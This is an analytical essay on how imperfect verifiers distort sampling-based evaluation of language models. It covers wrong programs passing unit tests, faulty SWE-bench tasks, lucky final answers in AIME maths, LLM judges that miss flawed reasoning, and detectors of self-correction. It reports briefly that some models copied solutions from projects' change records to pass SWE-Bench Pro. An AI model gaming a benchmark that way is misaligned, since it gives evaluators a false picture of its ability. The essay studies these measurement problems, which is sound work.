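A wrong program that passes the tests can do more harm than no program. To account for this harm, Stroebl and colleagues gave a correct submission a value of 1, no submission a value of 0, and a wrong submission a loss of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8. They reshuffled 200 samples per task 1,000 times and computed the average reward for each limit on the number of attempts. The best limit was often below 10, even with no penalty for drawing more samples. With a loss of 4, it was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in the comparison, and with a large enough loss it was zero.

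Limiting the number of attempts helps because passing programs are more likely to be wrong on later attempts, when mostly hard tasks are left. In the study's simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of tasks are easy, with p = 0.87, and the rest are hard, with p = 0.13. All correct programs pass, and wrong programs pass with probability f = 0.25. Of the programs that pass on the first attempt, 84% are correct. This share falls to 58% for programs that pass on the second attempt, after the first has failed, and to 42% on the third. If a wrong submission loses L times what a correct one gains, another attempt is worthwhile only when the share is above L/(1 + L). For L = 1 the threshold is 50%, so two attempts are best. For L = 4 it is 80%, so one attempt is best, and for L = 8 it is 89%, so it is best to make none.

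These limits do not hold for every model. In the Code Llama and Command families, the share of wrong programs grew much more slowly, and the best limit was much higher when the loss was small. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. The right value of L also depends on the application. A researcher plotting coverage has no such loss to consider, but the falling precision still matters, because in the example most of the problems that first pass on the third attempt do so with a wrong program.

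### Whether false negatives matter less

Stroebl and colleagues call false negatives "less of a problem" because one can keep sampling until a correct solution passes. They are discussing proof checkers, which have no false positives, and the claim holds for them as long as some correct proofs can pass. Their experiments cannot show whether it also holds for unit tests, because they removed the tasks that would have tested it. On these 14 HumanEval tasks and 29 MBPP tasks, some programs passed the extended tests but failed the original ones. Stroebl and colleagues report that including these tasks did not significantly change the results.

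Based on the formula for the ceiling, the claim seems to fail once f is above zero, because the ceiling then also depends on s. With p = 0.3 and f = 0.1, reducing s from 1 to 0.1 lowers the ceiling from 81% to 30%. When correct programs pass less often, the user has to draw more samples before one passes, which gives wrong programs more chances to pass first.

Stroebl and colleagues also doubted whether tests that fail every correct solution occur in practice, but some real tests fail almost all of them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an example from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that OpenAI selected in 2024 with the help of software engineers to remove such faults. The tests for one problem import a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentions, so a working fix that uses any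 other name fails. Suppose that a model writes a working fix in 20% of its attempts and that one working fix in 1,000 happens to use the name. Then 250 attempts have a 5% chance of producing a pass. The tests for another problem check for fixes to three bugs, although the description covers only one.

When tests require details that the description leaves out, a pass may indicate that the solution was in the model's training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description did not mention. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the parameter had been added to Django around version 4.1. On such problems, a model trained on more of the project's history can have higher coverage without being better at programming. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce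 details of original fixes from memory.

False negatives do the most harm when there are few attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* tested a language model that scored proposed fixes. With one attempt per problem, discarding fixes that scored below 0.5 reduced the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because no second attempt could replace a correct fix that was discarded.

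### Stronger models and the same tests

In October 2026, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reanalyzed the samples that Stroebl and colleagues had released and found that stronger models' wrong programs pass the tests more often. On HumanEval, f, the share of wrong programs that pass, rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. The rank correlation between f and single-sample accuracy was 0.97 across 17 models on HumanEval and 0.95 across ten models on MBPP, where 1 would mean identical orderings.

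The paper presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, but the two studies measured different things. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that are wrong, P(wrong | passes), and found that it falls as models improve. The newer result concerns f, the share of wrong programs that pass, or P(passes | wrong). Both findings can be true at once. Take 1,000 programs from each of two invented models, and suppose that every correct program passes:

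| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 100 | 900 |
| Wrong programs | 900 | 100 |
| P(passes \| wrong), or f | 3% | 30% |
| Wrong programs that pass | 27 | 30 |
| All programs that pass | 127 | 930 |
| P(wrong \| passes) | 21% | 3% |

A wrong program from the strong model is ten times as likely to pass as one from the weak model. But the strong model writes far fewer wrong programs, and its 900 correct ones make up most of the passes. In general, the ratio of wrong to correct programs among those that pass is f·(1 − p) / (s·p), where p is the fraction of programs that are correct, f is the probability that a wrong program passes, and s is the probability that a correct one does. The ratio can therefore fall even when f rises, if p rises enough.

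A likely reason for the rise in f is that a strong model's wrong programs often fail only on unusual inputs, which the original tests rarely include. A weak model's wrong programs more often fail on ordinary inputs as well.

For rare successes, f matters more than the overall share of passing programs that are wrong. Suppose both models solve a hard task once in 10,000 attempts. If f on that task is 3% for the weak model and 30% for the strong model, about 300 of the weak model's wrong programs pass for every correct one, compared with about 3,000 of the strong model's. The strong model's passing programs are more often correct overall because it solves most tasks often, but this advantage disappears on the tasks it almost never solves.

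However, an average f cannot be applied to a single task. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* also ran 80,403 CodeContests programs on the example tests that come with each problem, using the full set of tests as the truth. The value of f was zero on most tasks and high on a few. Stronger models again had a higher f, but this evidence is weaker because the full set includes the faulty tests that Brown and colleagues found, so some programs counted as wrong may have been correct.

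When a verifier gives a score, researchers can correct for the difference between models by setting a separate threshold for each one. They can't do this with unit tests, which have no threshold. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* compared two sizes of Llama 3.1 on mathematics problems, using 19 reward models, which are models trained to score answers. At a fixed threshold, the larger Llama model's wrong answers passed more often than the smaller one's with 16 of the 19 reward models. When the threshold was set separately for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often with only 9 of the 19.

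### The SWE-bench audits

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required particular details of the code, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description did not mention. Another 5.1% had other faults.

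The audit covered only problems that o3 often failed, so it was much better suited to finding false negatives than false positives. If weak tests let wrong fixes to a problem pass every time, that problem would be among the other 362, which the engineers did not review. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that some fixes that passed all the developers' tests were still wrong, and that scores were noticeably higher when researchers ran only the test files changed in the original fix. The study recommends running all the developers' tests, except those for things like coding style, and checking the fixes that pass.

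OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly faulty, and two groups reviewed them separately. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) to be broken, while human engineers, five per task, judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

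The groups disagreed most about tests that check too little and so let an incomplete fix pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. The true figure could be higher than both, because neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag.

The pass rate is hard to reconcile with the audit. A rate of 80.3% means about 587 tasks passed, but by the engineers' count only 482 tasks were not broken, so at least 105 passes must be on tasks they considered broken. Tests that check too little were the main fault in only about 69 tasks, so at least 36 passes came on tasks with a different main fault, such as overly strict tests or a misleading description. Either some of these tasks were less broken than the engineers thought, or the model had information that the description did not give.

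The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. More tests would not catch this copying, because a copied solution can be correct.

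## Mathematics checked by the final answer

Answer matching, the usual verifier in mathematics, checks only the final answer, whereas unit tests run the whole program. It ignores the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Researchers who use it to test whether a model can solve a problem by valid reasoning will therefore also count solutions that reach the right answer by flawed reasoning. Here f is the share of flawed solutions that end in the right answer. Its size matters in the dispute over whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities to a base model, because the best-known evidence comes from coverage curves that extend to 1,024 samples per problem.

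### Curves that cross

Yue and colleagues compared four base models, three sizes of Qwen2.5 and one Llama 3.1, with versions trained by reinforcement learning to give right answers. The benchmarks ranged from the school problems of GSM8K to AIME24, the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Base and trained models received the same prompt, without worked examples. Yue and colleagues drew 128 samples per problem on most benchmarks and 1,024 on AIME24. The base models overtook the trained ones after tens or hundreds of samples. They did so even against Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, two trained models known for strong AIME24 results, although training gave a lead of nearly 30% at the start.

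The differences at large k are often small. For one model, Qwen2.5-7B, the paper gives coverage at several stages of training on 821 olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH and on MATH500, a set of 500 problems:

| Qwen2.5-7B | Omni-MATH, k = 1 | Omni-MATH, k = 256 | MATH500, k = 1 | MATH500, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| After 150 training steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
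| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

After 150 steps, the trained model was slightly behind the base model on one benchmark and slightly ahead on the other. With more training, its single-sample accuracy kept rising, but its coverage at 256 samples fell to 5.2 points below the base model's on Omni-MATH.

Yue and colleagues also listed which AIME24 problems each version of Qwen2.5-7B solved at least once. The base model solved 23 of the 30 problems. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Yue and colleagues read this as support for their conclusion that training added no new solutions.

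### How much guessing could explain

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would be right once in 1,000 tries on average. Its coverage after k tries would be 1 − 0.999^k, which is 12% at k = 128, 23% at k = 256 and 64% at k = 1,024. With 1,024 guesses per problem, it would solve about 19 of 30 problems, as many as the trained model. The match is a coincidence, since neither model guesses at random, but it means that solving 19 or even 23 problems is not by itself evidence of reasoning.

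A language model's real f could be lower or higher than one in 1,000. It is close to zero for a problem where the model's flawed solutions keep arriving at the same wrong number, and it can be far higher where a common mistake happens to lead to the right one. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes an example from AIME24, a problem about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola. Qwen2.5-32B reached the right answer, 480, even though it assumed that the rhombus was a square, which the problem does not say, and then misplaced the point where the diagonals cross.

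Guessing could make the curves cross even if training had extended the model's abilities. Suppose the trained model can solve 50% of the problems and never guesses the rest correctly, while the base model can solve 40% and has f = 0.0005. At 1,024 samples, the base model's apparent coverage is 64%, compared with 50% for the trained model. Such a difference in f is plausible because training makes outputs less varied, and a model with more varied wrong answers will hit the right one by chance more often. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its outputs were about as varied as the base model's. Its coverage improved slightly but remained below the base model's. The experiment shows that variety alone does not explain the gap, but it does not separate lucky answers from those reached by solving the problem.

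The same doubt applies to the rise in coverage on MATH from 0.27% with one sample to 57% with 10,000 that Brown and colleagues measured for Pythia-160M. If the model could not solve any of the problems but had a one-in-12,000 chance of guessing each answer per sample, its coverage would also reach 57% after 10,000 samples. Its actual average rate of correct answers per sample, 0.27%, was about 30 times higher. Guessing could account for both figures if some answers are small numbers the model writes often and others are long expressions it almost never writes. But the model might also solve the easiest problems by simple pattern matching or recall.

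Researchers could test this by scoring the outputs for each problem against the answers to other problems. If coverage stayed near 57% with these mismatched answers, guessing would be enough to explain it. A much lower figure would show that the outputs depend on the problem, but not that the reasoning was valid, because a model can also guess from clues in the question.

### Reading the solutions

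The most direct way to find out how many right answers are lucky is to read the reasoning. Brown and colleagues did this for 105 solutions by Llama-3-8B-Instruct to GSM8K problems, all with final answers that matched the key. They read three solutions per problem and grouped the problems by how often the model's samples matched:

| Samples matching the key | Problems in group | Solutions read | Valid reasoning | Flawed reasoning | Key was wrong |
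|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 5 | 15 | 11 | 1 | 3 |
| 10–25% | 10 | 30 | 27 | 3 | 0 |
| 25–75% | 29 | 30 | 28 | 2 | 0 |
| 75–100% | 84 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

The three solutions in the last column are for the problem with a faulty answer key that Llama-3-70B-Instruct never matched. The smaller model matched that key at least three times, so it got credit for a wrong answer. This one error lowered the stronger model's coverage and raised the weaker model's.

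Of the other 102 solutions, 96 (94%) had valid reasoning. This is good evidence against widespread guessing on GSM8K, but it covers problems that the model solves fairly often. If 5% of samples in the hardest group matched the key, and one match in 12 was lucky, as in the table, f would be about 0.4%. That error is minor when p is 5%, but with the same f on a problem that the model could never solve by valid reasoning, 1,000 samples would contain at least one lucky answer about 98% of the time.

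To check rarer successes, Yue and colleagues took the GSM8K problems that a model got right at least once but in fewer than 5% of its samples, and read every solution with the right answer. The base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. Both models had valid solutions to 7 of the 8 hardest problems in a set of mathematics problems with pictures.

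On AIME24, they first tried to remove problems that were easy to guess. They had Qwen2.5-7B answer each problem many times without reasoning, and dropped those it got right occasionally but in fewer than about 5% of attempts. This removed 12 of the 30 problems. The curves for the other 18 followed a similar pattern to those for the full set. Among these 18, the base model reached the right answer at least once on seven hard problems. Five of the seven had a valid solution, one had none, and one was ambiguous because the solution skipped steps. The trained model reached the right answer at least once on six hard problems, and four of those had valid solutions.

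These checks support the view that base models can reach rare solutions by reasoning, and they show no sign that the base model got right answers by luck more often than the trained one. But the samples are very small. With five valid cases out of six, a 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 36% to almost 100%. The filter also removes only problems whose answers the model can guess without reasoning, so it might not remove one like the rhombus problem.

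Deciding whether reasoning is valid is difficult. Yue and colleagues print two base-model solutions as correct, one of them to a question about how many residents of a town own four kinds of object. In the final calculation, the model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and twice 234 and gets 805 instead of 905. Both totals are 100 too low, so the errors cancel when the model subtracts one from the other, and its answer of 73 is right. The method is sound, so it would be unfair to call this a guess, but a strict grader would reject the solution.

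### Adding a judge to the metric

Reading solutions by hand is too slow for thousands of samples per problem. Wen and colleagues therefore proposed CoT-Pass@K, which counts a sample as a success only if its final answer is right and a judge approves its reasoning. If D of N samples meet both conditions, the estimate for one problem is

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(N−D, K) / C(N, K)

This is the usual pass@k estimator with a stricter count of successes. The judge is DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model prompted to go through the solution step by step, list any errors and finish with a yes or no.

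The judge sometimes gives different verdicts on the same solution, so it checks each solution three times. Wen and colleagues report results under three rules, which accept a solution if at least one, at least two, or all three verdicts are positive. They argue that requiring all three makes false positives much rarer, but this holds only if the judge's mistakes are independent, which is doubtful when the same model reads the same text each time.

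They applied the metric to Qwen2.5-32B and to DAPO-Qwen-32B, which other researchers had trained from it. With ordinary pass@k, the base model again caught up with the trained one. With CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every K up to 1,024. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, which came out after the base model's training data ended, so the base model could not have memorized the solutions. The trained model's lead was less apparent on MATH500 and AMC23, because the base model found approved solutions within a few tries. On Minerva, training brought no improvement.

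Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding right answers could improve reasoning. In their model, a valid chain of thought gives the right answer with probability s and a flawed one with probability f. If a fraction p of the chains are valid, the average reward is s·p + f·(1 − p), the same formula as for a detector's measured rate. The training method compares each solution with the average for its group. On average, valid solutions score above the group average by (1 − p)(s − f) and flawed ones below it by p(s − f). If s is larger than f, training makes valid reasoning more common.

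This holds on average over many samples, but most rewarded solutions can still be flawed. With p = 0.001, s = 1 and f = 0.01, ten of every eleven are. When Wen and colleagues repeated the training of DAPO-Qwen-32B, the model answered most of the easier training problems correctly after 180 steps, but according to the judge, a substantial share of those answers had flawed reasoning.

### What the judge responds to

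CoT-Pass@K is only as good as the judge's ability to recognize flawed reasoning behind a right answer. Wen and colleagues checked the judge by hand on some of the hardest problems and considered it reliable but not infallible. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested it on solutions they had deliberately damaged. They took 720 solutions with right answers, written by two Qwen3.5 models to problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese, and made four altered copies of each. Two copies kept the right answer, but one had a single number changed in the middle of the reasoning and the other lacked the last quarter of the reasoning. The third had only its final answer changed, and the fourth had the right answer replaced by the same wrong number everywhere it appeared.

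The original judge and two larger ones checked every version three times. The table shows how often most of their verdicts were positive:

| Version of the solution | Original judge | V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 90.1% | 92.9% | 97.8% |
| One number changed in the reasoning | 91.9% | 93.1% | 98.2% |
| Last quarter of the reasoning deleted | 86.7% | 85.1% | 92.1% |
| Final answer changed | 70.6% | 18.1% | 34.3% |
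| Wrong answer used throughout | 61.8% | 24.6% | 54.2% |

None of the judges reacted measurably to a changed number in the reasoning. The two larger judges rejected most solutions with a wrong final answer, but they rejected fewer when the reasoning contained the same wrong number. Taşaltı and colleagues conclude that these two mainly check whether the reasoning and the answer agree. The original judge, by contrast, approved most solutions with a wrong final answer.

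Answer matching already removes wrong answers in CoT-Pass@K, so the judge can improve on ordinary pass@k only by rejecting flawed reasoning that leads to a right answer. Edits that imitated this case had little effect on its verdicts. Even under the strictest voting rule, the original judge accepted 42.2% of the solutions with a changed number and only 36.4% of the unaltered ones, partly because the rule counts a missing verdict as a rejection.

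However, these edits were much milder than the flaws in the base model's lucky solutions. If one number is wrong but the later steps use the right one, a judge could reasonably treat it as a typo. Taşaltı and colleagues did not check by hand whether later steps depended on the altered numbers. The original judge did catch a much larger error, the assumption that a rhombus is a square. The audit shows that the judge misses small errors in otherwise sound solutions, but not how often it misses an invalid argument.

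The metric still separates some models. Taşaltı and colleagues measured the share of problems with a right answer but no approved solution, which is the gap between pass@64 and CoT-Pass@64. Over four competition benchmarks, the gap averaged 19.7 percentage points for Qwen2.5 models and 4.1 points for the newer Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models. For one of the newer models, Qwen3.5-9B-Base, it was zero on all four benchmarks. The original judge, which was used only on the Qwen2.5 models, gave them an average gap of 20.1 points.

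Higher accuracy does not fully explain the difference. On a Turkish olympiad, two Qwen2.5 models and one newer model all had a pass@64 of 59.4%. When the judge also had to approve the reasoning, the Qwen2.5 scores fell by 43.8 and 46.9 points, while the newer model's fell by 18.8. For a single sample, the average drop was about the same for both generations, at 2.7 and 2.0 points. The drop grew with k for the Qwen2.5 models, as it would if lucky answers were accumulating on problems they could not solve. The judge is therefore probably detecting some real weakness in the Qwen2.5 solutions, though no one has shown what it is. This uncertainty matters for the dispute over reinforcement learning, which is largely about Qwen2.5 models.

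Part of the gap can also come from the judge running out of tokens before it reaches a verdict. The solution then goes unapproved, which lowers the score as if the judge had found an error. For one set of solutions by newer models, the gap was 5.7 points with Gemma4 as the judge and 1.4 with Qwen3.6. Counting Gemma4's unfinished verdicts as approvals would remove as much as 92.7% of its gap.

### Solutions that succeed only at the end

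A different test for guessing needs no judge. In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cut a solution off partway, let the model finish it 128 times and counted how often it reached the right answer. Repeating this at successively later points shows how the chance of success changes. If the reasoning contributes to the answer, the chance should rise when the model completes an important step. In some solutions, it stayed near zero almost to the end and then jumped. Bachmann and colleagues read examples and found that such a late jump very often meant that the model had guessed, which its output sometimes stated explicitly.

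Bachmann and colleagues measured how common late jumps were among right answers to AIME 2024 problems, leaving out problems that a model always solved. The share was 20% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 14% for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 6% for Llama 3.1 8B and 5% for Llama 3.1 70B. Among models trained to reason, it was 10% for Qwen3-0.6B and zero for Qwen3-32B. On AIME 2025, they flagged the solutions with late jumps, recalculated pass@k for the two Qwen2.5 models, and found that the ordinary scores were strongly inflated.

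These percentages are shares of right answers, and the effect of lucky guesses on coverage depends on which problems they occur on. A few guesses don't change coverage if the problem also has 200 valid solutions, but if only two of 1,024 samples have the right answer, both could be guesses, and the problem would count as solved without any valid solution.

A late jump could also occur when a model follows a sound plan but usually fails at the last calculation, so it doesn't prove that the model guessed. The method can also miss lucky answers that come from a flawed argument. After Qwen2.5-32B treated the rhombus as a square and set up its faulty equation, most continuations would probably have reached 480, so the chance of success would have risen well before the end. A judge that reads the argument may catch this kind of error, so it could be useful to combine the two methods.

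### What the base models can reach

There is good evidence that base models can solve many more of these problems than their single-sample scores suggest. Human readers found valid solutions to most of the hard problems they checked. Lucky guesses are also less likely to explain the base model's lead on Minerva, since the study drew only 128 samples per problem and many of the answers are not simple integers. Even after taking reasoning into account, Wen and colleagues found that training did not improve results on Minerva, though they studied a different trained model and suggest that its training data had too little in common with Minerva's physics problems. The curves for code cross in the same way, but faulty tests are a greater concern there than lucky guesses.

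Yue and colleagues also ran a test that does not depend on right answers, measuring the probability the base model assigned to solutions written by the trained model. These solutions were about as probable as the more probable of the base model's own, which suggests that training had not produced a new kind of reasoning. But the test covered only two AIME24 problems, with 16 solutions from each model.

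The stronger claim, that reinforcement learning did not let the models solve any new problems, is much less certain, especially on AIME. It depends on problems that a base model solved only a few times in 1,024 samples, where lucky answers matter most. Qwen2.5 models had the most late jumps in the comparison by Bachmann and colleagues. They also had large gaps between pass@64 and CoT-Pass@64. Only four problems separate the base and trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B on AIME24, so a few lucky solutions could change the result.

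The opposite claim, that the trained models can reason through problems the base models cannot, is no better supported. It depends on a judge that approved 92% of solutions with a number changed in the reasoning, and the hand checks found about the same share of problems solved by luck in base and trained models. If a base model could solve a problem with valid reasoning once in 1,000 tries, and guessed evenly between 0 and 999 whenever its reasoning failed, it would produce about as many lucky answers as valid ones. Drawing more samples would not let answer matching settle the dispute for problems solved this rarely.

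## Self-correction in base models, where no verifier exists

The dispute over reinforcement learning also concerns how models reason. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, went back over its own steps more often as training progressed, a change that became known as its "aha moment". If the base model already did this occasionally, training only made an existing behavior more common. To find out, researchers have to count how often a base model rechecks or revises its own reasoning.

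No verifier can count revisions, because a revision depends on how a sentence relates to the ones before it, and an answer key doesn't record that. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) tried to write a rule for the simplest kind of revision, in which a model restates the quantity from its last step with a different value. A language model checked 50 of the rule's flags and confirmed only five. The rule also missed all 19 changes of value that two language models both recognized.

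Researchers therefore describe the behavior in words and build a detector from the description. The elicitation probability p is then the frequency of whatever the description covers, so it depends on how they define the behavior.

### Keywords and a judge

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for self-reflection in six base models. These were Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-Math-7B, and DeepSeek-V3-Base, the 685-billion-parameter model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero. They sampled eight responses to each of 500 MATH training questions at each of ten temperatures, for a total of 40,000 responses per model.

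The first detector was a list of 15 words and phrases, including "recheck", "reconsider", "double-check" and "think again". The list left out "wait" and "try again", which often appeared where the model was not reflecting. The second detector was OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, acting as a judge, which sorted responses into four categories: irrelevant or incoherent text, an attempt without self-reflection, an attempt with self-reflection, and code alone. It was prompted to count any form of self-reflection, including a change of approach without any of the keywords.

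Liu and colleagues used both a keyword rule and a judge because each made mistakes that the other could catch. The keyword rule flagged a response in which a model searching for a number k wrote that it would increase k "and check again", although this was an ordinary step in the search. The judge flagged a response in which a model looking for the largest number below 500 divisible by both 3 and 4 tried 496, noted that 3 does not divide it, and moved on to 492. Liu and colleagues considered that flag a mistake. They combined the detectors by what they call cross-validation, which appears to mean that both had to flag a response.

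This rule discards reflection that uses no keyword, although finding such cases was one reason for adding the judge. Liu and colleagues print three passages to show that DeepSeek-V3-Base reflects, one of which includes "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." None of the three contains a phrase from their keyword list. The rule's sensitivity also probably differs between model families, since Llama often wrote "think again", while the DeepSeek models never wrote "re-evaluate", "re-examine" or "verify again".

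Liu and colleagues published each detector's rates only as bar charts. They conclude that nearly all the base models already reflect, and that DeepSeek-V3-Base does so a "decent amount". In the chart that compares the detectors, a question counts if at least one of its eight responses is flagged, so the chart shows coverage at k = 8. A detector that wrongly flagged 2% of responses would mark about 15% of questions for a model that never reflected. The three printed passages are better evidence that the behavior exists, because readers can judge them for themselves, but they do not give a rate.

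Liu and colleagues tested only R1-Zero, the trained model, for a link between reflection and correct answers. They took questions on which it had reflected at least once in eight tries, drew 100 responses to each, and compared accuracy with and without reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the reflective responses were no more accurate than the others. Labeling errors would have made any real difference look smaller. Suppose reflective responses are 10 percentage points more accurate, but only half of the flagged responses and 5% of the unflagged ones are reflective. The measured difference is then 4.5 points.

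### Four behaviors in a number game

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) asked why reinforcement learning helped some base models more than others. They trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. Both models started with low scores, but Qwen ended at about 60% and Llama at about 30%.

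They labeled four behaviors: verification (checking an intermediate result), backtracking (dropping an approach after finding an error), subgoal setting (splitting the problem into steps) and backward chaining (working back from the target). They again used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had it count the separate occurrences of each behavior in each response, with one question per behavior. Before any training, Qwen had much higher average counts for all four than Llama-3.2-3B or the far larger Llama-3.1-70B.

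Gandhi and colleagues describe the behaviors as easy to identify and do not report comparing the judge's labels with human labels. They ran the judge at temperature 0 to make its answers reproducible, but reproducible answers can still be wrong.

The training experiments give indirect support. Llama was fine-tuned on Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote when instructed to backtrack, and it then improved about as much as Qwen under reinforcement learning. Solutions with wrong answers worked equally well if they showed the right behaviors, while placeholder text of the same length did not help. These behaviors therefore seem to matter for training, but the experiments do not test the judge's false-positive rate, so they cannot confirm how often the untrained models showed them.

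The judge's sensitivity may also have changed over the course of Qwen's training. Early on, Qwen wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried one combination after another without commenting on them. A judge that detects verification from such remarks would count less of it, even if Qwen was still testing every result.

### Human labels that reverse a trend

Kou and colleagues compared judges with people on OLMo-3 7B, an open model whose developers released checkpoints from every stage of training. A sentence counted as a revision if it changed an earlier value, negated an earlier statement or restarted a derivation. Ten annotators with PhD-level training labeled 60 sentences, without knowing the judges' labels, and settled each label by discussion. Some sentences came from the base model and some from a late stage of reinforcement learning. The table shows the estimated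 share of sentences that were revisions, weighted to correct for how the sample was chosen:

| Labels from | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Human panel | 1.3% | 15.9% |
| First judge (Qwen2.5-7B) | 26.0% | 12.9% |
| Second judge (gpt-oss-20b) | 1.5% | 12.9% |

Training halved the rate of revision by the first judge's labels but raised it about twelvefold by the panel's. If the panel was right, the first judge's false-positive rate was at least 25% on the base model's sentences and at most 15% on the trained model's, so a single correction would not have worked for both models.

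On individual sentences, the first judge agreed with the panel only slightly less than the second did. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.64 for the first judge and 0.71 for the second. The two judges still produced opposite trends, because the behavior was found in only one sentence in 77. When a behavior is that rare, an error rate that is tolerable on a balanced sample can produce more errors than there are real instances.

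The audit is small, and the 95% interval for the panel's rate after training runs from 4.4% to 36.0%. The 1.3% may also not apply to other base models. OLMo-3's developers included reasoning traces in a late phase of pretraining, so its base model was trained on many examples of written self-correction.

Keyword counts are also unreliable for comparing stages of training, because a keyword's precision can change. The panel judged only 2 of 27 uses of "wait" from early pretraining to be reflective, compared with 15 of 27 after the phase that included reasoning traces, so the precision of a rule based on this word would have risen from 7% to 56%. Other models hardly use the word. Kou and colleagues found no "wait" in 424,454 tokens from the base model Qwen2.5-32B, although Liu and colleagues had found phrases such as "double-check" in smaller Qwen2.5 models.

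### Requiring two detectors to agree

When researchers accept only outputs that two detectors both flag, the combined false-positive rate is f₁·f₂ and the combined sensitivity is s₁·s₂, provided that the detectors' errors are independent. Errors are independent if a flag from one detector does not change the probability of a flag from the other, both among outputs with the behavior and among outputs without it.

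Suppose that 100 of 100,000 responses contain self-correction. A keyword rule has s = 0.6 and f = 0.02, and a judge has s = 0.9 and f = 0.05:

| Detector | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | 0.60 | 0.02 | 60 | 1,998 | 2.9% |
| Judge | 0.90 | 0.05 | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| Both, independent errors | 0.54 | 0.001 | 54 | 100 | 35% |
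| Both, shared errors | 0.54 | 0.01 | 54 | 999 | 5.1% |

In the last row, the judge flags half of the keyword rule's false positives instead of 5%. The combined false-positive rate is then 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, ten times the product of the two detectors' separate rates. If the judge flagged all of the keyword rule's false positives, adding it would not lower the false-positive rate at all. Even a correlation of 0.03 between the two detectors' false flags would double the combined rate compared with independent errors.

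In the study by Liu and colleagues, the keyword detector and the judge probably made some of the same mistakes, because the judge's prompt included the keyword list as examples of explicit self-reflection. The phrase "check again" in a response could mislead both. Kou and colleagues guarded against this by deleting an opening word such as "wait" from a sentence before the judge read it. This made the judge's errors less dependent on the keyword, but they were still common, because their first judge found far too many revisions in the base model.

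Accepting outputs that either detector flags has the opposite effect. In the example, sensitivity rises to 0.96 and the false-positive rate to 0.069. This would keep the reflection that contains no keywords, which Liu and colleagues hoped to find, but also nearly all of both detectors' false positives.

### What agreement shows without trusted labels

When two detectors label the same output differently, one of them is wrong, so without any further assumptions, their overall error rates must add up to at least the share of outputs on which they disagree. On OLMo-3's base model, the two judges' revision rates were 26.0% and 1.5%. They must therefore have disagreed on at least 24.5% of the weighted sample, so their error rates added up to at least 24.5%. Human labels were needed to determine which judge was wrong.

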